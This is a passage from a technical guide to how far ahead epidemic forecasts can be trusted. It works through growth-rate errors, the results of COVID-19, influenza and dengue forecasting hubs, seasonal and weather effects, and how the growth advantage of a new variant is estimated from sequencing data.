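Neither value is extreme. With a generation interval of five days, an error of 0.02 in the growth rate changes R by about 10 per cent. A drift of 0.001 a day in the growth rate corresponds to about the rise of 0.03 a week in the region's R. More data can reduce the first error but not the second, because past data can't show how contacts will change next month.

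Projections can extend further ahead when an infection has a longer generation interval. If the interval is 15 days, the same 10 per cent error in R changes a four-week projection by a factor of only about 1.2.

The error factors are the same whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking, but the same factor means more unexpected patients when the forecast is higher. If true admissions are 1.75 times the forecast, a hospital expecting 490 a week gets about 370 more than it planned for. If R is 1.2 and the hospital expects 2,780 a week, it gets about 2,090 more.

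### Why deaths can be forecast further ahead

Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks already have the infection. A forecast of deaths therefore depends less on future contacts than a forecast of infections does. But a forecaster who has only death counts gets no benefit from this, because those counts also show past infections late. The number of days over which the forecaster has to guess transmission is

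horizon − delay from infection to outcome + delay from infection to data.

With the delays used earlier, 7 days from infection to admission and 19 to death, a forecast for 28 days ahead requires this many days of guessing:

| Forecast of | From admissions data | From deaths data |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 35 | 47 |
| Admissions | 28 | 40 |
| Deaths | 16 | 28 |

Forecasting deaths four weeks ahead from past deaths requires extrapolating the trend for 28 days, as does forecasting admissions from past admissions. Using an early signal to predict a later outcome, such as admissions to predict deaths, shortens the extrapolation. If the growth rate is wrong by 0.02, a four-week forecast from admissions is off by a factor of about 1.4 for deaths and about 2.0 for infections.

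As in the 81-country forecasts, an R estimated from deaths is likely to be about three weeks out of date. The forecaster also has to assume that the share of infected people who die will stay the same, but a new treatment or a vaccination campaign for older people can change it within weeks.

Admissions are a reasonable compromise because criteria for admitting patients are more stable than testing policy (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2025, *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*).

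### What the COVID-19 forecast hubs found

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked American teams for unconditional forecasts. Most teams supplied conditional ones, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022). Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that distancing and other behaviour would change. The Hub's record of death forecasts from April 2020 to October 2021 therefore largely tests how long the conditions at the time of each forecast lasted.

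The Hub compared every model with a no-change baseline, which carries the latest weekly count forward and bases its prediction interval on past week-to-week differences. The scores are weighted interval scores averaged across the 50 states.

| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No-change baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Models that beat it | 11 | 19 |
| Scores of those models | 24.9–34.3 | 39.9–65.2 |

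Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than those one week ahead. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The models' advantage over the baseline still grew with the horizon. The best score was 30 per cent below the baseline's at one week and 43 per cent below it at four, because the baseline assumes no change and its error grows even faster. A forecast can therefore be more accurate than the alternatives and still be too inaccurate for planning.

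The ensemble did best overall, with 39 per cent less error than the baseline, and its 95 per cent intervals contained 90 per cent of outcomes. But it was less reliable than average in the weeks that mattered most to hospitals. Models generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling, as one would expect from forecasters who extend the recent trend or assume that growth will soon slow. During the waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than 80 per cent of outcomes.

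The case forecasts did much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million of them and found that only 7 of 22 teams' models beat the baseline at state level. Calibration, scores and coverage were worse at four weeks than at one. But even one-week forecasts were unreliable when cases were growing rapidly. In November 2020, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals for states and territories contained fewer than half of the outcomes one week ahead. Coverage fell below half again in the Delta and Omicron waves, and CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, cases in most places exceeded the upper limit of the ensemble's 95 per cent interval at every horizon.

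Judging models only by their forecasts at turning points can be misleading. A model that always predicts a sharp change will appear very accurate at turning points, as Cramer and colleagues warn, but it will be wrong in the many weeks when the trend continues.

The European hub covered 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) found that the ensemble's performance declined at longer horizons for cases but stayed stable over four weeks for deaths. They advise giving more weight to death forecasts than to case forecasts beyond two weeks. Because their scores compare models with one another, four-week death forecasts could still have been less accurate than one-week ones.

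Forecasts for Germany and Poland cover both changing and stable conditions. In late 2020, both governments were tightening restrictions, so *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, which new rules affect less. From January to April 2021, restrictions changed little. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that this made forecasting more straightforward, and that many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead. The models still performed poorly in March, when the Alpha variant drove cases up again under the same restrictions.

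A trend forecast beats the no-change baseline if the growth rate over the whole period turns out closer to the estimate than to zero. When the estimate of R is 0.88, the trend forecast does better as long as R averages less than about 0.94. When the estimate is 0.98, R has to average less than 0.99, and few estimates are precise enough to rely on that. This fits the results from 81 countries, where extending the trend helped only when the direction was clear.

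### Influenza forecasts since the pandemic

The most recent large record comes from FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting challenge. In the 2025–26 season, 34 teams submitted weekly forecasts of American hospital admissions. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) ranks the ensemble 7th of the 39 models that forecast regularly enough to be scored. The ensemble was one of only 12 models that consistently beat the no-change baseline in every jurisdiction.

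National admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked in the week ending 27 December at more than 40,000. The ensemble's 50 and 95 per cent intervals missed both the increase in late December and the fall in mid-January. Forecasters of seasonal influenza have decades of past waves to learn from, and no government was closing schools, so these misses suggest that turning points are hard to forecast even without a change in policy.

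Results from earlier seasons were similar. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) found that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 in 2022–23, and that accuracy and coverage fell at longer horizons. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, nine models, including the ensemble, had 95 per cent intervals that contained more than 90 per cent of outcomes. Coverage was lowest on 30 December, at the peak.

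German forecasters had the same trouble in the winter of 2024–25. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that most models beat simple benchmarks, but many predicted a curve that was too flat and turned too early. For severe respiratory infections in hospital, they predicted the turn for late January, but it came in mid-February.

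A model can rank high without producing usable intervals. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which adapts an AI method for generating images. In 2024–25 it ranked first of 36 models on the average weighted interval score, with 97.9, and 11th on the score relative to the baseline, but its 90 per cent intervals contained only 52.6 per cent of outcomes. A hospital that planned for the top of those intervals would have run short of beds far more often than it expected.

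New Zealand's 2025 forecasts erred in the opposite direction, with intervals that were somewhat too wide. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) evaluates 20 rounds of real-time forecasts up to 28 days ahead. The 95 per cent intervals contained 97.7 per cent of COVID-19 hospitalisations and 99.6 per cent of the influenza data. Error grew with the horizon for most outcomes. Intervals like these are safer for a hospital than Influpaint's, but they may lead it to keep too many beds empty.

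### Testing models on synthetic outbreaks

Forecast hubs cover few independent epidemics, because neighbouring states tend to have waves at the same time. Béchade and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating 324 outbreaks, each 300 days long, with different disease characteristics and mobility patterns. Every 20 days they used 14 models to forecast the number of hospitalised patients 7 and 14 days ahead, and ranked the results.

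Mechanistic models, which simulate transmission, ranked better at 14 days than at 7, while autoregressive models, which extrapolate from recent values, ranked worse. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the mechanistic models improved by only 0.01 to 0.05, while the baseline, an average of the past week, improved by 0.06. Part of the change therefore came from the autoregressive models falling behind. Even at 14 days, an autoregressive model that used past admissions, infections and mobility had the best average rank.

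The best model also depended on R. That autoregressive model did very well when R was above 1.2, but six others beat it when R was between 0.5 and 0.8, and a mechanistic model driven by mobility did best when R was below 0.5. Béchade and colleagues used these results to build an ensemble that changes its weights with the current R. It ranked best overall, closely followed by an ensemble that simply takes the median forecast. On Swedish COVID-19 data from 2020, the two scored 73.8 and 77.4 a week ahead, a small gain for a method that needs a good estimate of R and hundreds of training outbreaks.

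The spread of the models' forecasts correlated with the error of the median forecast (0.51), which is more useful for choosing a horizon. The error was usually small when the models agreed, but could be small or large when they disagreed. A forecaster with several models could therefore stop at the week when their forecasts begin to diverge. The simulated hospitals reported perfectly and without delay, so the relationship may be weaker in practice. Models can also agree closely and all be wrong if they share a false assumption, as most did about waning immunity in the Scenario Modeling Hub's Delta round.

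### Predicting a whole wave from its growth rate

A French model learns the usual course of the growth rate from past epidemic waves, as few as two, and adjusts it as new data arrive. COVID-19 waves in 2022–23 had no fixed season, so forecasters could not use the calendar as they do for influenza. But Shin, Paireau and Cauchemez (2026), who describe the model in *Leveraging regularity in COVID-19 growth rate dynamics for epidemic wave forecasting*, noticed that the growth rate followed a similar course from wave to wave.

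Suppose infections are growing by 6 per cent a day, and in past waves the growth rate then fell by 0.2 percentage points each day. If it does so again, it will reach zero after 30 days, when infections will peak at about 2.5 times their present level. A forecaster who held growth at 6 per cent would predict six times the present level by that day, and no peak. The forecast is sensitive to how fast the growth rate falls. If it falls by 0.15 points a day, the peak comes on day 40, at 3.3 times the present level.

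Shin and colleagues report weighted interval scores 27 to 61 per cent better than those of baseline models at 14 days, and say their method can also predict when a wave will peak and how high. This goes further than an earlier French study, *An ensemble model based on early predictors* (Paireau, Andronico and colleagues, 2022), which used early predictors of the growth rate to forecast hospital needs up to 14 days ahead.

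Such a forecast is still conditional on the next wave slowing down for the same reasons as the last ones, and two waves are very little evidence for that. A lockdown or a variant that escapes immunity could change the wave's shape. The method looks most promising for an infection that has settled into repeated waves under unchanging rules, and least suitable for a new epidemic, which has no past waves to learn from.

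### Setting the horizon from an error tolerance

The Greek results showed that no single number of weeks suits every epidemic, but a forecaster can calculate a horizon for each one. Suppose the region's hospitals can open enough extra beds for 30 per cent more patients than forecast.

1. Convert the tolerance to a logarithm: L = ln 1.3 = 0.262.
2. Estimate the possible mistake in today's growth rate, d. If the 80 per cent interval for R runs from 0.84 to 0.92, the upper end gives d = ln(0.92 ÷ 0.88) ÷ 5 = 0.009.
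3. Estimate the drift, c, from past periods that passed the same stability checks. If the growth rate rose by less than 0.014 in nine out of ten four-week periods, c is 0.014 ÷ 28 = 0.0005.
4. Find the day on which the two errors together use up the tolerance, by solving d × h + c × h²/2 = L. The answer is h = [√(d² + 2cL) − d] ÷ c, or 19 days.
5. Correct for delays. Add the delay from infection to the outcome, and subtract the delay from infection to the data. For admissions forecast from admissions these cancel, leaving 19 days. For deaths forecast from admissions, the horizon is 19 + 19 − 7 = 31 days. If the latest three days of data are too incomplete to use, subtract three from either figure.
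6. Look for scheduled changes. If schools reopen in six days, admissions will start to respond about a week later, on day 13. The forecast should stop there or include the reopening.

The fourth step assumes that both errors go in the bad direction at once. If the errors are independent, their squares add instead, and the horizon is 24 days. The cautious assumption is better when running out of beds would be much worse than having some empty.

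The table gives the cautious answer for other tolerances, before any correction for delays. The steady trend uses the values above, and the unsteady trend uses an error of 0.02 and a drift of 0.001.

| Outcome may exceed forecast by | Steady trend | Unsteady trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 days | 4 days |
| 30% | 19 days | 10 days |
| 50% | 26 days | 14 days |
| 100% | 37 days | 22 days |

A four-week forecast for the region is still possible with a tolerance of 30 per cent, but it needs a wider interval. By day 28 the two errors multiply admissions by about 1.38 if they are independent and 1.57 if they add up, so the upper limit should be between 670 and 770. The epidemiologist's original limit of 650 was a little too low.

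These calculations depend on c, the hardest value to estimate. The forecaster should therefore run the same method on past dates, using only the data available then, and score the forecasts at each horizon against the no-change baseline. If the four-week forecasts did worse than the baseline, or their 80 per cent intervals contained only half the outcomes, the published forecast should cover less than four weeks, even if the formula gives 28 days.

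## Assumptions about season and weather

The horizon calculation needed only the size of any drift in the growth rate, but when the drift is seasonal, a forecaster usually knows its direction too. The region's four-week forecast starts on 5 October and assumes that the mean temperature will stay near September's 13 °C. October is normally colder than September in a temperate region, so that assumption will probably fail even in an ordinary year. It is better to assume that the weather will follow its usual course and then work out how that affects R.

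### Three ways to model season

The simplest method needs no weather data. It makes the transmission rate follow a smooth yearly cycle:

transmission rate = yearly average × [1 + a × cos(2π × days since the peak ÷ 365)].

Here a is the size of the seasonal cycle. If a is 0.2, transmission is 20 per cent above average at the peak and 20 per cent below it six months later. The formula has the same seasonal pattern every year, with a single peak. Forecasters need several years of data to estimate a and the peak date, which they don't have for a new pathogen.

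For influenza, modellers often use humidity instead. Low humidity goes with longer survival of the virus, according to *Assessing the influence of climate on wintertime SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks*. A common formula is

R = susceptible share × [R_low + (R_high − R_low) × e^(−0.18q)],

where q is the number of grams of water vapour in a kilogram of air, and R_low and R_high are the values of R in very humid and completely dry air if everybody were susceptible. Suppose these are 1.2 and 2.2, and 60 per cent of people are susceptible. In dry winter air, with q at 3, R is 1.07 and influenza spreads. In humid summer air, with q at 12, R is 0.79.

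During the 2010s, American forecasters built humidity into models in which people recover from influenza and later become susceptible again. Some used a statistical filter to correct the model whenever new case data arrived. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020) review this work in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* and find mixed evidence for using climate data in forecasts. In the few direct comparisons for influenza and dengue, statistical models did slightly better than models that simulate transmission. One of the best performers in CDC's 2016–17 influenza contest combined the opinions of experts. Humidity helps explain why influenza comes in winter, but a forecaster with data from many past winters can learn the seasonal pattern from the dates of past cases.

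Mosquito-borne diseases respond to weather with a delay. Temperature affects how fast mosquitoes develop, how often they bite and how quickly the virus multiplies inside them. Rain fills the containers in which larvae grow, but drought can also help mosquitoes, because people store water. Lowe, Stewart-Ibarra and colleagues (2017), in *Climate services for health*, used this formula for monthly dengue cases in Machala, a port city in Ecuador:

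log(expected cases) = log(population) + constant + month effect + year effect + b₁ × rainfall 1 month ago + b₂ × minimum temperature 1 month ago + b₃ × El Niño index 3 months ago.

The El Niño index measures how much warmer than usual the surface of the central Pacific is. The month effect captures the ordinary yearly pattern, so the weather terms mainly explain why one March differs from another. The formula is linear in temperature, so warming always moves its predicted cases in the same direction. But dengue transmission peaks at about 26 to 29 °C, so the formula could fail in a heatwave.

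### When season can be ignored

The table compares a forecast that includes a yearly cycle with one that holds R constant. The cycle has *a* = 0.2, and the generation interval is five days.

| | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From the winter peak:** R | −0.5% | −2% | −15% |
| New infections | −0.5% | −4% | −60% |
| **From the steepest rise, in autumn:** R | +5% | +9% | +20% |
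| New infections | +7% | +29% | 6.7 times as many |

A forecaster can usually leave season out of a two-week forecast, because the latest estimate of R already reflects the present season. At four weeks, season hardly matters in midwinter, but in autumn it raises infections by more than a quarter. If the seasonal cycle were half as large, the autumn increase would be 14 per cent. A twelve-week forecast should include season unless there is good evidence that the cycle is very small.

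If transmission in the region peaks in early January, its seasonal rise is fastest very close to 5 October. R would then rise from 0.88 to 0.96 in four weeks, and weekly admissions would fall only to about 630 instead of 490. The seasonal effect alone would therefore bring admissions close to the forecast's original upper limit of 650. R would pass 1 by mid-November, even with no change in behaviour.

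### The summer of 2020

In May 2020, Baker, Yang and colleagues concluded in *Susceptible supply limits the role of climate in the early SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* that summer would not substantially limit the pandemic's growth. Some people had hoped that spring that warm, humid weather would end the COVID-19 pandemic in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers simulated the pandemic with several degrees of sensitivity to climate, based on what was known about other coronaviruses. They concluded that even humid places would have severe outbreaks without effective control measures.

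This is because season multiplies R by a modest factor, and R was far above 1 when almost everyone was susceptible. Suppose R would average 2.5 over the year in a fully susceptible population, and a is again 0.2.

| Susceptible share | R in midsummer | R in midwinter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.90 | 2.85 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 |

When 95 per cent of the population is susceptible, infections nearly double in each generation even in midsummer, but when 40 per cent is susceptible, the epidemic grows or shrinks depending on the season. People who expected COVID-19 to disappear in summer because influenza does were comparing a new virus with one to which many people have some immunity.

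Cases climbed that summer in the hot southern United States, and in India during the monsoon, which refuted the claim that warm weather would stop the virus by itself. Weather could still have had an effect, since contacts were changing at the same time and cases might have risen faster in winter. *Assessing the influence of climate on wintertime SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks* suggests that high susceptibility had hidden the seasonal pattern, and leaves open how much climate would matter as immunity grew. A forecaster who ignores season should therefore reconsider that choice as an epidemic continues.

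### Average climate, forecast weather and observed weather

If a model includes weather, the forecaster has to supply future weather values. The average climate for the date is always available, but it misses unusual years. Weather and seasonal climate forecasts can predict some of the departure from average, but their errors generally grow with lead time. The weather that actually occurs is the most accurate input, but it isn't known when the forecast is made.

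Researchers often test forecasts using observed weather, which they would not have had when making a real forecast. Lowe and colleagues point out that most earlier dengue studies made their predictions in retrospect, with climate data that would have been available only after the outbreak. Suppose dengue cases rise by 30 per cent for each extra degree in the previous month, and a seasonal temperature forecast is typically wrong by one degree. The temperature error alone would put a real dengue forecast off by about 30 per cent, but a test with observed temperatures would show none of that error.

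Such a test still shows whether the dengue forecast would have been right if the weather had been known. A modeller can repeat the test with archived climate forecasts. The difference in error between the two tests is how much not knowing the weather adds to the forecast error.

Mosquito-borne diseases are easier to forecast in this respect, because the first weeks of a forecast depend on weather that has already happened. In the Ecuador formula, January's dengue depends on December's rain and temperature and on October's El Niño index. *Climate variation and serotype competition drive dengue outbreak dynamics in Singapore* reports that a model using only the best values available on each issue date was still 32 per cent better than a seasonal baseline at eight weeks. The model also tracked which types of the dengue virus were circulating, so the improvement can't be attributed to climate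 alone. Its forecasts were weaker around the peaks of late 2015 and 2016.

### Dengue forecasts for Ecuador and Vietnam

Lowe and colleagues fitted their formula to data from 2002 to 2015 and made a forecast for January to November 2016, starting from 1 January, when one of the strongest El Niño events on record had just peaked. For rain and temperature, they used 24 runs of an American climate model, each with slightly different starting conditions. The model's nearest grid point was about 1,200 metres above sea level and at least 6 °C too cold for Machala, so they used a neighbouring point over the sea and corrected its remaining bias.

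| Month in 2016 | Average incidence per 100,000, 2011–15 | Forecast chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 90% |
| March | 15 | 90% |
| May | 51 | 54% |
| June | 95 | 24% |
| September | 21 | 31% |

Local officials compare current dengue cases with the average for the previous five years, which would have led them to expect a peak in June. The model correctly predicted a peak in March. As it also predicted, incidence was above average from January to April and below average from June, although its median forecast was too high in every month.

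This is an impressive result for a forecast of almost a year, but it covers one season in one city. Lowe and colleagues chose a favourable year, since seasonal climate forecasts are more accurate during El Niño and may be less reliable in neutral years. They also had to guess the year effect for 2016. Zika was arriving as chikungunya had in 2015, when doctors mistook many chikungunya cases for dengue, so they reused the 2015 value.

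Colón-González, Bastos and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam*, forecasting monthly cases in 63 provinces up to six months ahead. They tried 128 combinations of predictors on data from 2007 to 2016, using archived climate forecasts from the UK Met Office. They then combined the five best models with a baseline that predicts the seasonal average every year.

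One month ahead, the combined forecast had about 42 per cent less error than the baseline. It remained more accurate up to three months ahead, but at six months its error was 12.5 per cent larger than the baseline's. It also tended to predict too many cases, and this bias grew at longer horizons. In many provinces, the seasonal average was more accurate between February and June, especially in March and April.

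It is unclear how much of the early advantage came from climate, because the models also used the previous month's cases, which are very informative one month ahead and which the baseline ignored. The team picked the five best models using the same years it scored them on, which probably makes them look slightly better than they are. In a forecast for May to October 2020, the combined model scored 110 and the baseline 125 (lower is better). The 95 per cent interval for the model's score ran from 102 to 575, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

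Better weather forecasts may help predict dengue at short range. Main, Sparrow and colleagues (2024), in *Skilful probabilistic medium-range precipitation and temperature forecasts over Vietnam*, found significant skill in archived forecasts for the rainy seasons of 2001 to 2020, but they did not test predictions of dengue. Even with good weather data, a model can fail when dengue departs from its usual seasonal pattern. *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control*, a study of the Mekong Delta, reports that recent disruptions to this pattern made its forecasts less accurate.

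### Brazil's forecasting challenges

Two Brazilian projects, Infodengue and Mosqlimate, have organised contests in which teams forecast dengue a whole season ahead. In 2024, six teams made forecasts for five states. No model was consistently the best, especially in that year's unusual climate, according to *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control*. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* reports that the centre's own climate-driven model was among the best in the record 2024 epidemic.

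VectorByte's *Dengue Forecasting Challenge* describes the rules of the 2025 contest, which covered all 27 of Brazil's federal units. Teams predicted weekly dengue cases for three past seasons and then for 2025–26. For each past season, they could use only data up to the middle of the year in which it began, so they could not use later weather data. Fifteen teams submitted 19 models, and the organisers accepted 15 of the models for the combined forecast.

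*Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025* (Coelho, 2025) ranked the models on the first two test seasons, combined the top five and scored the combination on the third, 2024–25. The combination was on average 12 per cent more accurate than the best single model, and more consistent across states. Choosing the models on earlier seasons makes this a fairer comparison than the one in Vietnam. But the teams built their models in 2025, when they already knew that 2024 had been extreme, so only the forecast for 2025–26 was a true prediction. The 12 per cent gain also measures the benefit of combining models, and provides little evidence about the value of climate data.

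Season-ahead forecasts remain very uncertain. *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases* used past cases to forecast Brazil's total for 2024–25. It gave a 50 per cent chance of at most 1.5 million cases and a 90 per cent chance of at most 3.8 million. Both limits were far higher than those for the previous two seasons, mainly because the data now included the extreme 2023–24 season.

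*Nota Informativa 10* (2026), a Brazilian government briefing, reports that Infodengue's model projects about 1.7 million suspected cases for 2026–27. An El Niño was forecast for the same period when the Pan American Health Organization published *El Niño in the Americas, 2026–2027* (2026) in July, but the organisation called the strength and location of its effects uncertain. Health officials planning for 1.7 million cases should also plan for a much larger number.

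### School terms, holidays and counting season twice

Schools close in summer and families travel at Christmas, so contacts change at the same times every year. The effect on cases can look like an effect of weather. A yearly cycle fitted to past cases therefore includes these changes in contacts. Lowe and colleagues say their month effect partly reflects people's movements during holidays.

A forecaster who adds a separate school effect to a fitted seasonal cycle counts the holidays twice. Suppose that between June and August, warmer weather lowers transmission by 10 per cent and school holidays lower it by 12 per cent. The fitted cycle will show the combined fall of 21 per cent, so if R is 1.30 in June, it should be about 1.03 in August. Subtracting another 12 per cent for the holidays gives 0.91, so the model predicts a shrinking epidemic when infections will still be growing slowly.

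If schools keep their usual dates, the easiest solution is to use the fitted cycle alone. If they don't, the forecaster has to separate the effect of school holidays from that of weather, using places or years in which the two did not coincide. Germany's states, for example, start their summer holidays on different dates in similar weather. Another option is to take contacts from a survey and let the seasonal term affect only the chance of infection per contact. However, contact counts can be misleading at holidays. On Christmas Day 2021, for example, people had few contacts, but those contacts were long.

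With only one year of data, it may be impossible to separate the effects of weather and behaviour. In the first winter of the pandemic, a rise in transmission could have come from cold weather or from people relaxing their precautions, and it is hard to tell which from the hospital data behind Hong and colleagues' behavioural model. Forecasts based on the two explanations may be similar for the next few weeks, but they will differ in spring.

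Extending a trend in R can also count the effect of season twice. In one of the earlier examples, R in the region was rising by 0.03 a week. In early October, a yearly cycle with a = 0.2 would alone raise R by about 0.02 a week. If the forecaster extends the whole trend and then adds the cycle, the forecast rise in R is 0.05 a week. The forecaster should first subtract the seasonal part from the trend, then either explain the remaining 0.01 a week or let it fade.

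Lauer and colleagues note that reported cases can fall during holidays without any change in transmission, for instance because fewer people visit a doctor. A model fitted to several Decembers of such data may wrongly include a December drop in transmission and predict it for future years.

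## Assumptions about the pathogen and immunity

Seasonal changes in transmission are gradual and come at about the same time each year, but a new variant can change transmission within weeks, in any month. It can also spread for some time while total infections are falling. Every forecast therefore depends on assumptions about the pathogen and people's immunity to it, even if the forecaster doesn't state them.

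### What can change within four weeks

| Assumption | What it affects | Likely change within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Transmissibility | R | Large if a new variant takes over |
| Generation interval | How fast infections grow at a given R | Same |
| Severity | Admissions and deaths per infection | Same, or if infections move into older age groups |
| Escape from immunity | Susceptible share | Large if a new variant takes over |
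| Waning of immunity | Susceptible share | Usually small |

The first four seldom change much while one strain dominates, but one strain can replace another quickly. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Du, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Delta variant took about two months to go from none to all of the sequenced samples in the United States, and Omicron took half as long.

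Waning immunity changes R more slowly. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024) modelled England's first Omicron wave with protection from a booster dose waning at a rate of 1 in 200 a day and immunity from infection at 1 in 360. In the region, 45 per cent of people are immune. If their immunity waned at the booster rate and left no protection, R would rise from 0.88 to 0.97 in four weeks, or to 0.93 at the infection rate. The real effect is smaller, because people usually keep some protection, and new infections and vaccinations make up for part of the loss. As with season, a forecaster who extends a trend in R should not add waning separately. Waning matters much more over six months, as the Scenario Modeling Hub's Delta projections showed.

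### Two strains in one falling total

Suppose the region has 1,000 new infections a day, and a new variant causes 2 per cent of them. Infections with the old strain shrink by 3 per cent a day and those with the new one grow by 7 per cent a day. After t days,

total = 980 × e^(−0.03t) + 20 × e^(0.07t).

The last column shows a forecast made on day 0 by assuming that the total will keep falling at its current rate of 2.8 per cent a day.

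| Day | Old strain | New strain | Total | New strain's share | Trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 1,000 |
| 14 | 644 | 53 | 697 | 8% | 676 |
| 28 | 423 | 142 | 565 | 25% | 457 |
| 42 | 278 | 378 | 656 | 58% | 309 |
| 56 | 183 | 1,008 | 1,191 | 85% | 208 |

Total infections fall for 30 days. The trend forecast is nearly right at two weeks, but at four weeks infections are 24 per cent above it. By day 56 they are almost six times the forecast and 19 per cent above their starting level.

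A forecast made around day 30 would do worse. From day 24 to day 37, total infections stay between about 560 and 590 a day, but only because one strain's decline happens to cancel the other's growth. R for all infections is therefore close to 1, and the epidemic looks stable. A forecaster who assumed R would stay there would expect about 560 infections on day 58, when there will be 1,330.

The total stops falling when the new strain's share reaches

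old strain's daily decline ÷ difference between the two growth rates,

which here is 0.03 ÷ 0.10, or 30 per cent. If the old strain were shrinking by only 1 per cent a day and the difference were the same, the turn would come at a share of 10 per cent. A rule that waits until a variant causes half of infections, like the one used to invalidate Scenario Modeling Hub projections, would take effect on day 39 in this example, nine days after the turn.

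### Growth advantage from sequencing

Laboratories can detect the new strain long before it shows in the total. They sequence a sample of positive tests and count how many belong to each variant. If both growth rates are constant, the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line:

log[share ÷ (1 − share)] = constant + s × days.

The slope, s, is the growth advantage, which is the difference between the two growth rates. Suppose the region's laboratory sequences 500 samples a week and finds the new variant in 10 of them at first and in 71 three weeks later. The log odds have risen from −3.89 to −1.80 in 21 days, so s is 0.10 a day.

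Sequence counts alone give only this difference, as *On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) explains. An advantage of 0.10 could mean −3 and +7 per cent a day, or −12 and −2 per cent, in which case there is no new wave. To separate the two rates, the forecaster also needs the growth rate of total infections:

old strain's growth rate = total growth rate − share × s.

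On day 21 the total is falling by 1.6 per cent a day, and the new strain makes up 14 per cent of it. The new strain's daily growth rate is 0.10 higher than the old strain's, so the old strain's rate is −0.016 − (0.14 × 0.10) = −0.030 and the new strain's is +0.070.

The method assumes that laboratories are equally likely to sequence either variant. If they start favouring samples that look like the new variant, its share rises faster in the data than among infections. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (2026) fits such lines to variant takeovers in the UK and warns against reading the slopes as direct estimates of transmissibility.

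With 500 sequences a week, the estimate becomes usable after three or four weeks.

| Weekly samples | 95% interval for s |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.07 to 0.13 |

Even after four samples, the upper end of the interval implies nearly twice as many infections with the new strain four weeks later as the central estimate. Real intervals should be wider still, because sequences from one outbreak or one hospital tend to be alike. *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026) describes a model that allows for this extra variation.

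Experience in 2022 was similar. Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, reconstructed which sequences had been available on past dates in eight countries. Estimates of a variant's advantage changed sharply in its first one to three weeks, then settled. When the standard model forecast variants' shares 30 days ahead, its average error was about 6 percentage points in the UK and the United States and 12 in Vietnam, which had far fewer sequences. The median error was under 2 points in every country, so most forecasts were close and a few were badly wrong. About 200 sequences a week removed most of the avoidable error, and 1,000 were fully sufficient. Forecasts for countries with few sequences improved when the model pooled their data with other countries'.

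Delay can cancel the advantage of an early signal. According to Du and colleagues, American variant data took 26 days on average to appear. With that delay, data from samples taken on day 21 in the example would arrive on day 47, more than two weeks after infections started rising. With a one-week delay, they would arrive on day 28, just before the rise. The region's warning limit, a 10 per cent share for new variants, would be passed on day 17 but appear in the data on day 43 with the 26-day delay, or on day 24 with the one-week delay.

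England had a faster way to identify Omicron than sequencing. A common PCR test failed to detect one of the virus's genes in the BA.1 form of Omicron but detected it in Delta. On 15 December 2021, 64,000 positive samples had a result from this test, while about 29,000 had been sequenced.

To use a growth advantage in a projection, the forecaster can:

1. Extend the fitted line to estimate today's share, because the newest samples are already old.
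2. Multiply total infections by that share to get a separate count for each strain.
3. Project each strain with its own growth rate, or its own R and generation interval.
4. Add the results, and repeat with other values of s from its interval.

*The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections* (2022) describes a model that works this way, fitting the line to the last two or three months of data. The model treats the advantage as constant over a short period, but according to the paper, shares can depart from the line in the long term. Grouping several variants with different growth rates as one can make this happen even sooner.

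### Higher transmissibility or immune escape

A variant can spread faster because each contact is more likely to infect, or because it can infect people who are immune to the old strain. At first, case counts look the same in both cases. Suppose a variant has an R of 1.32 in the region, 50 per cent above the old strain's 0.88. The table shows what happens next if contact rates stay constant and people are infectious for five days.

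| | More transmissible | Escapes immunity |
|---|---|---|
| R if everyone were susceptible | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Susceptible share | 55% | 82.5% |
| R at the start | 1.32 | 1.32 |
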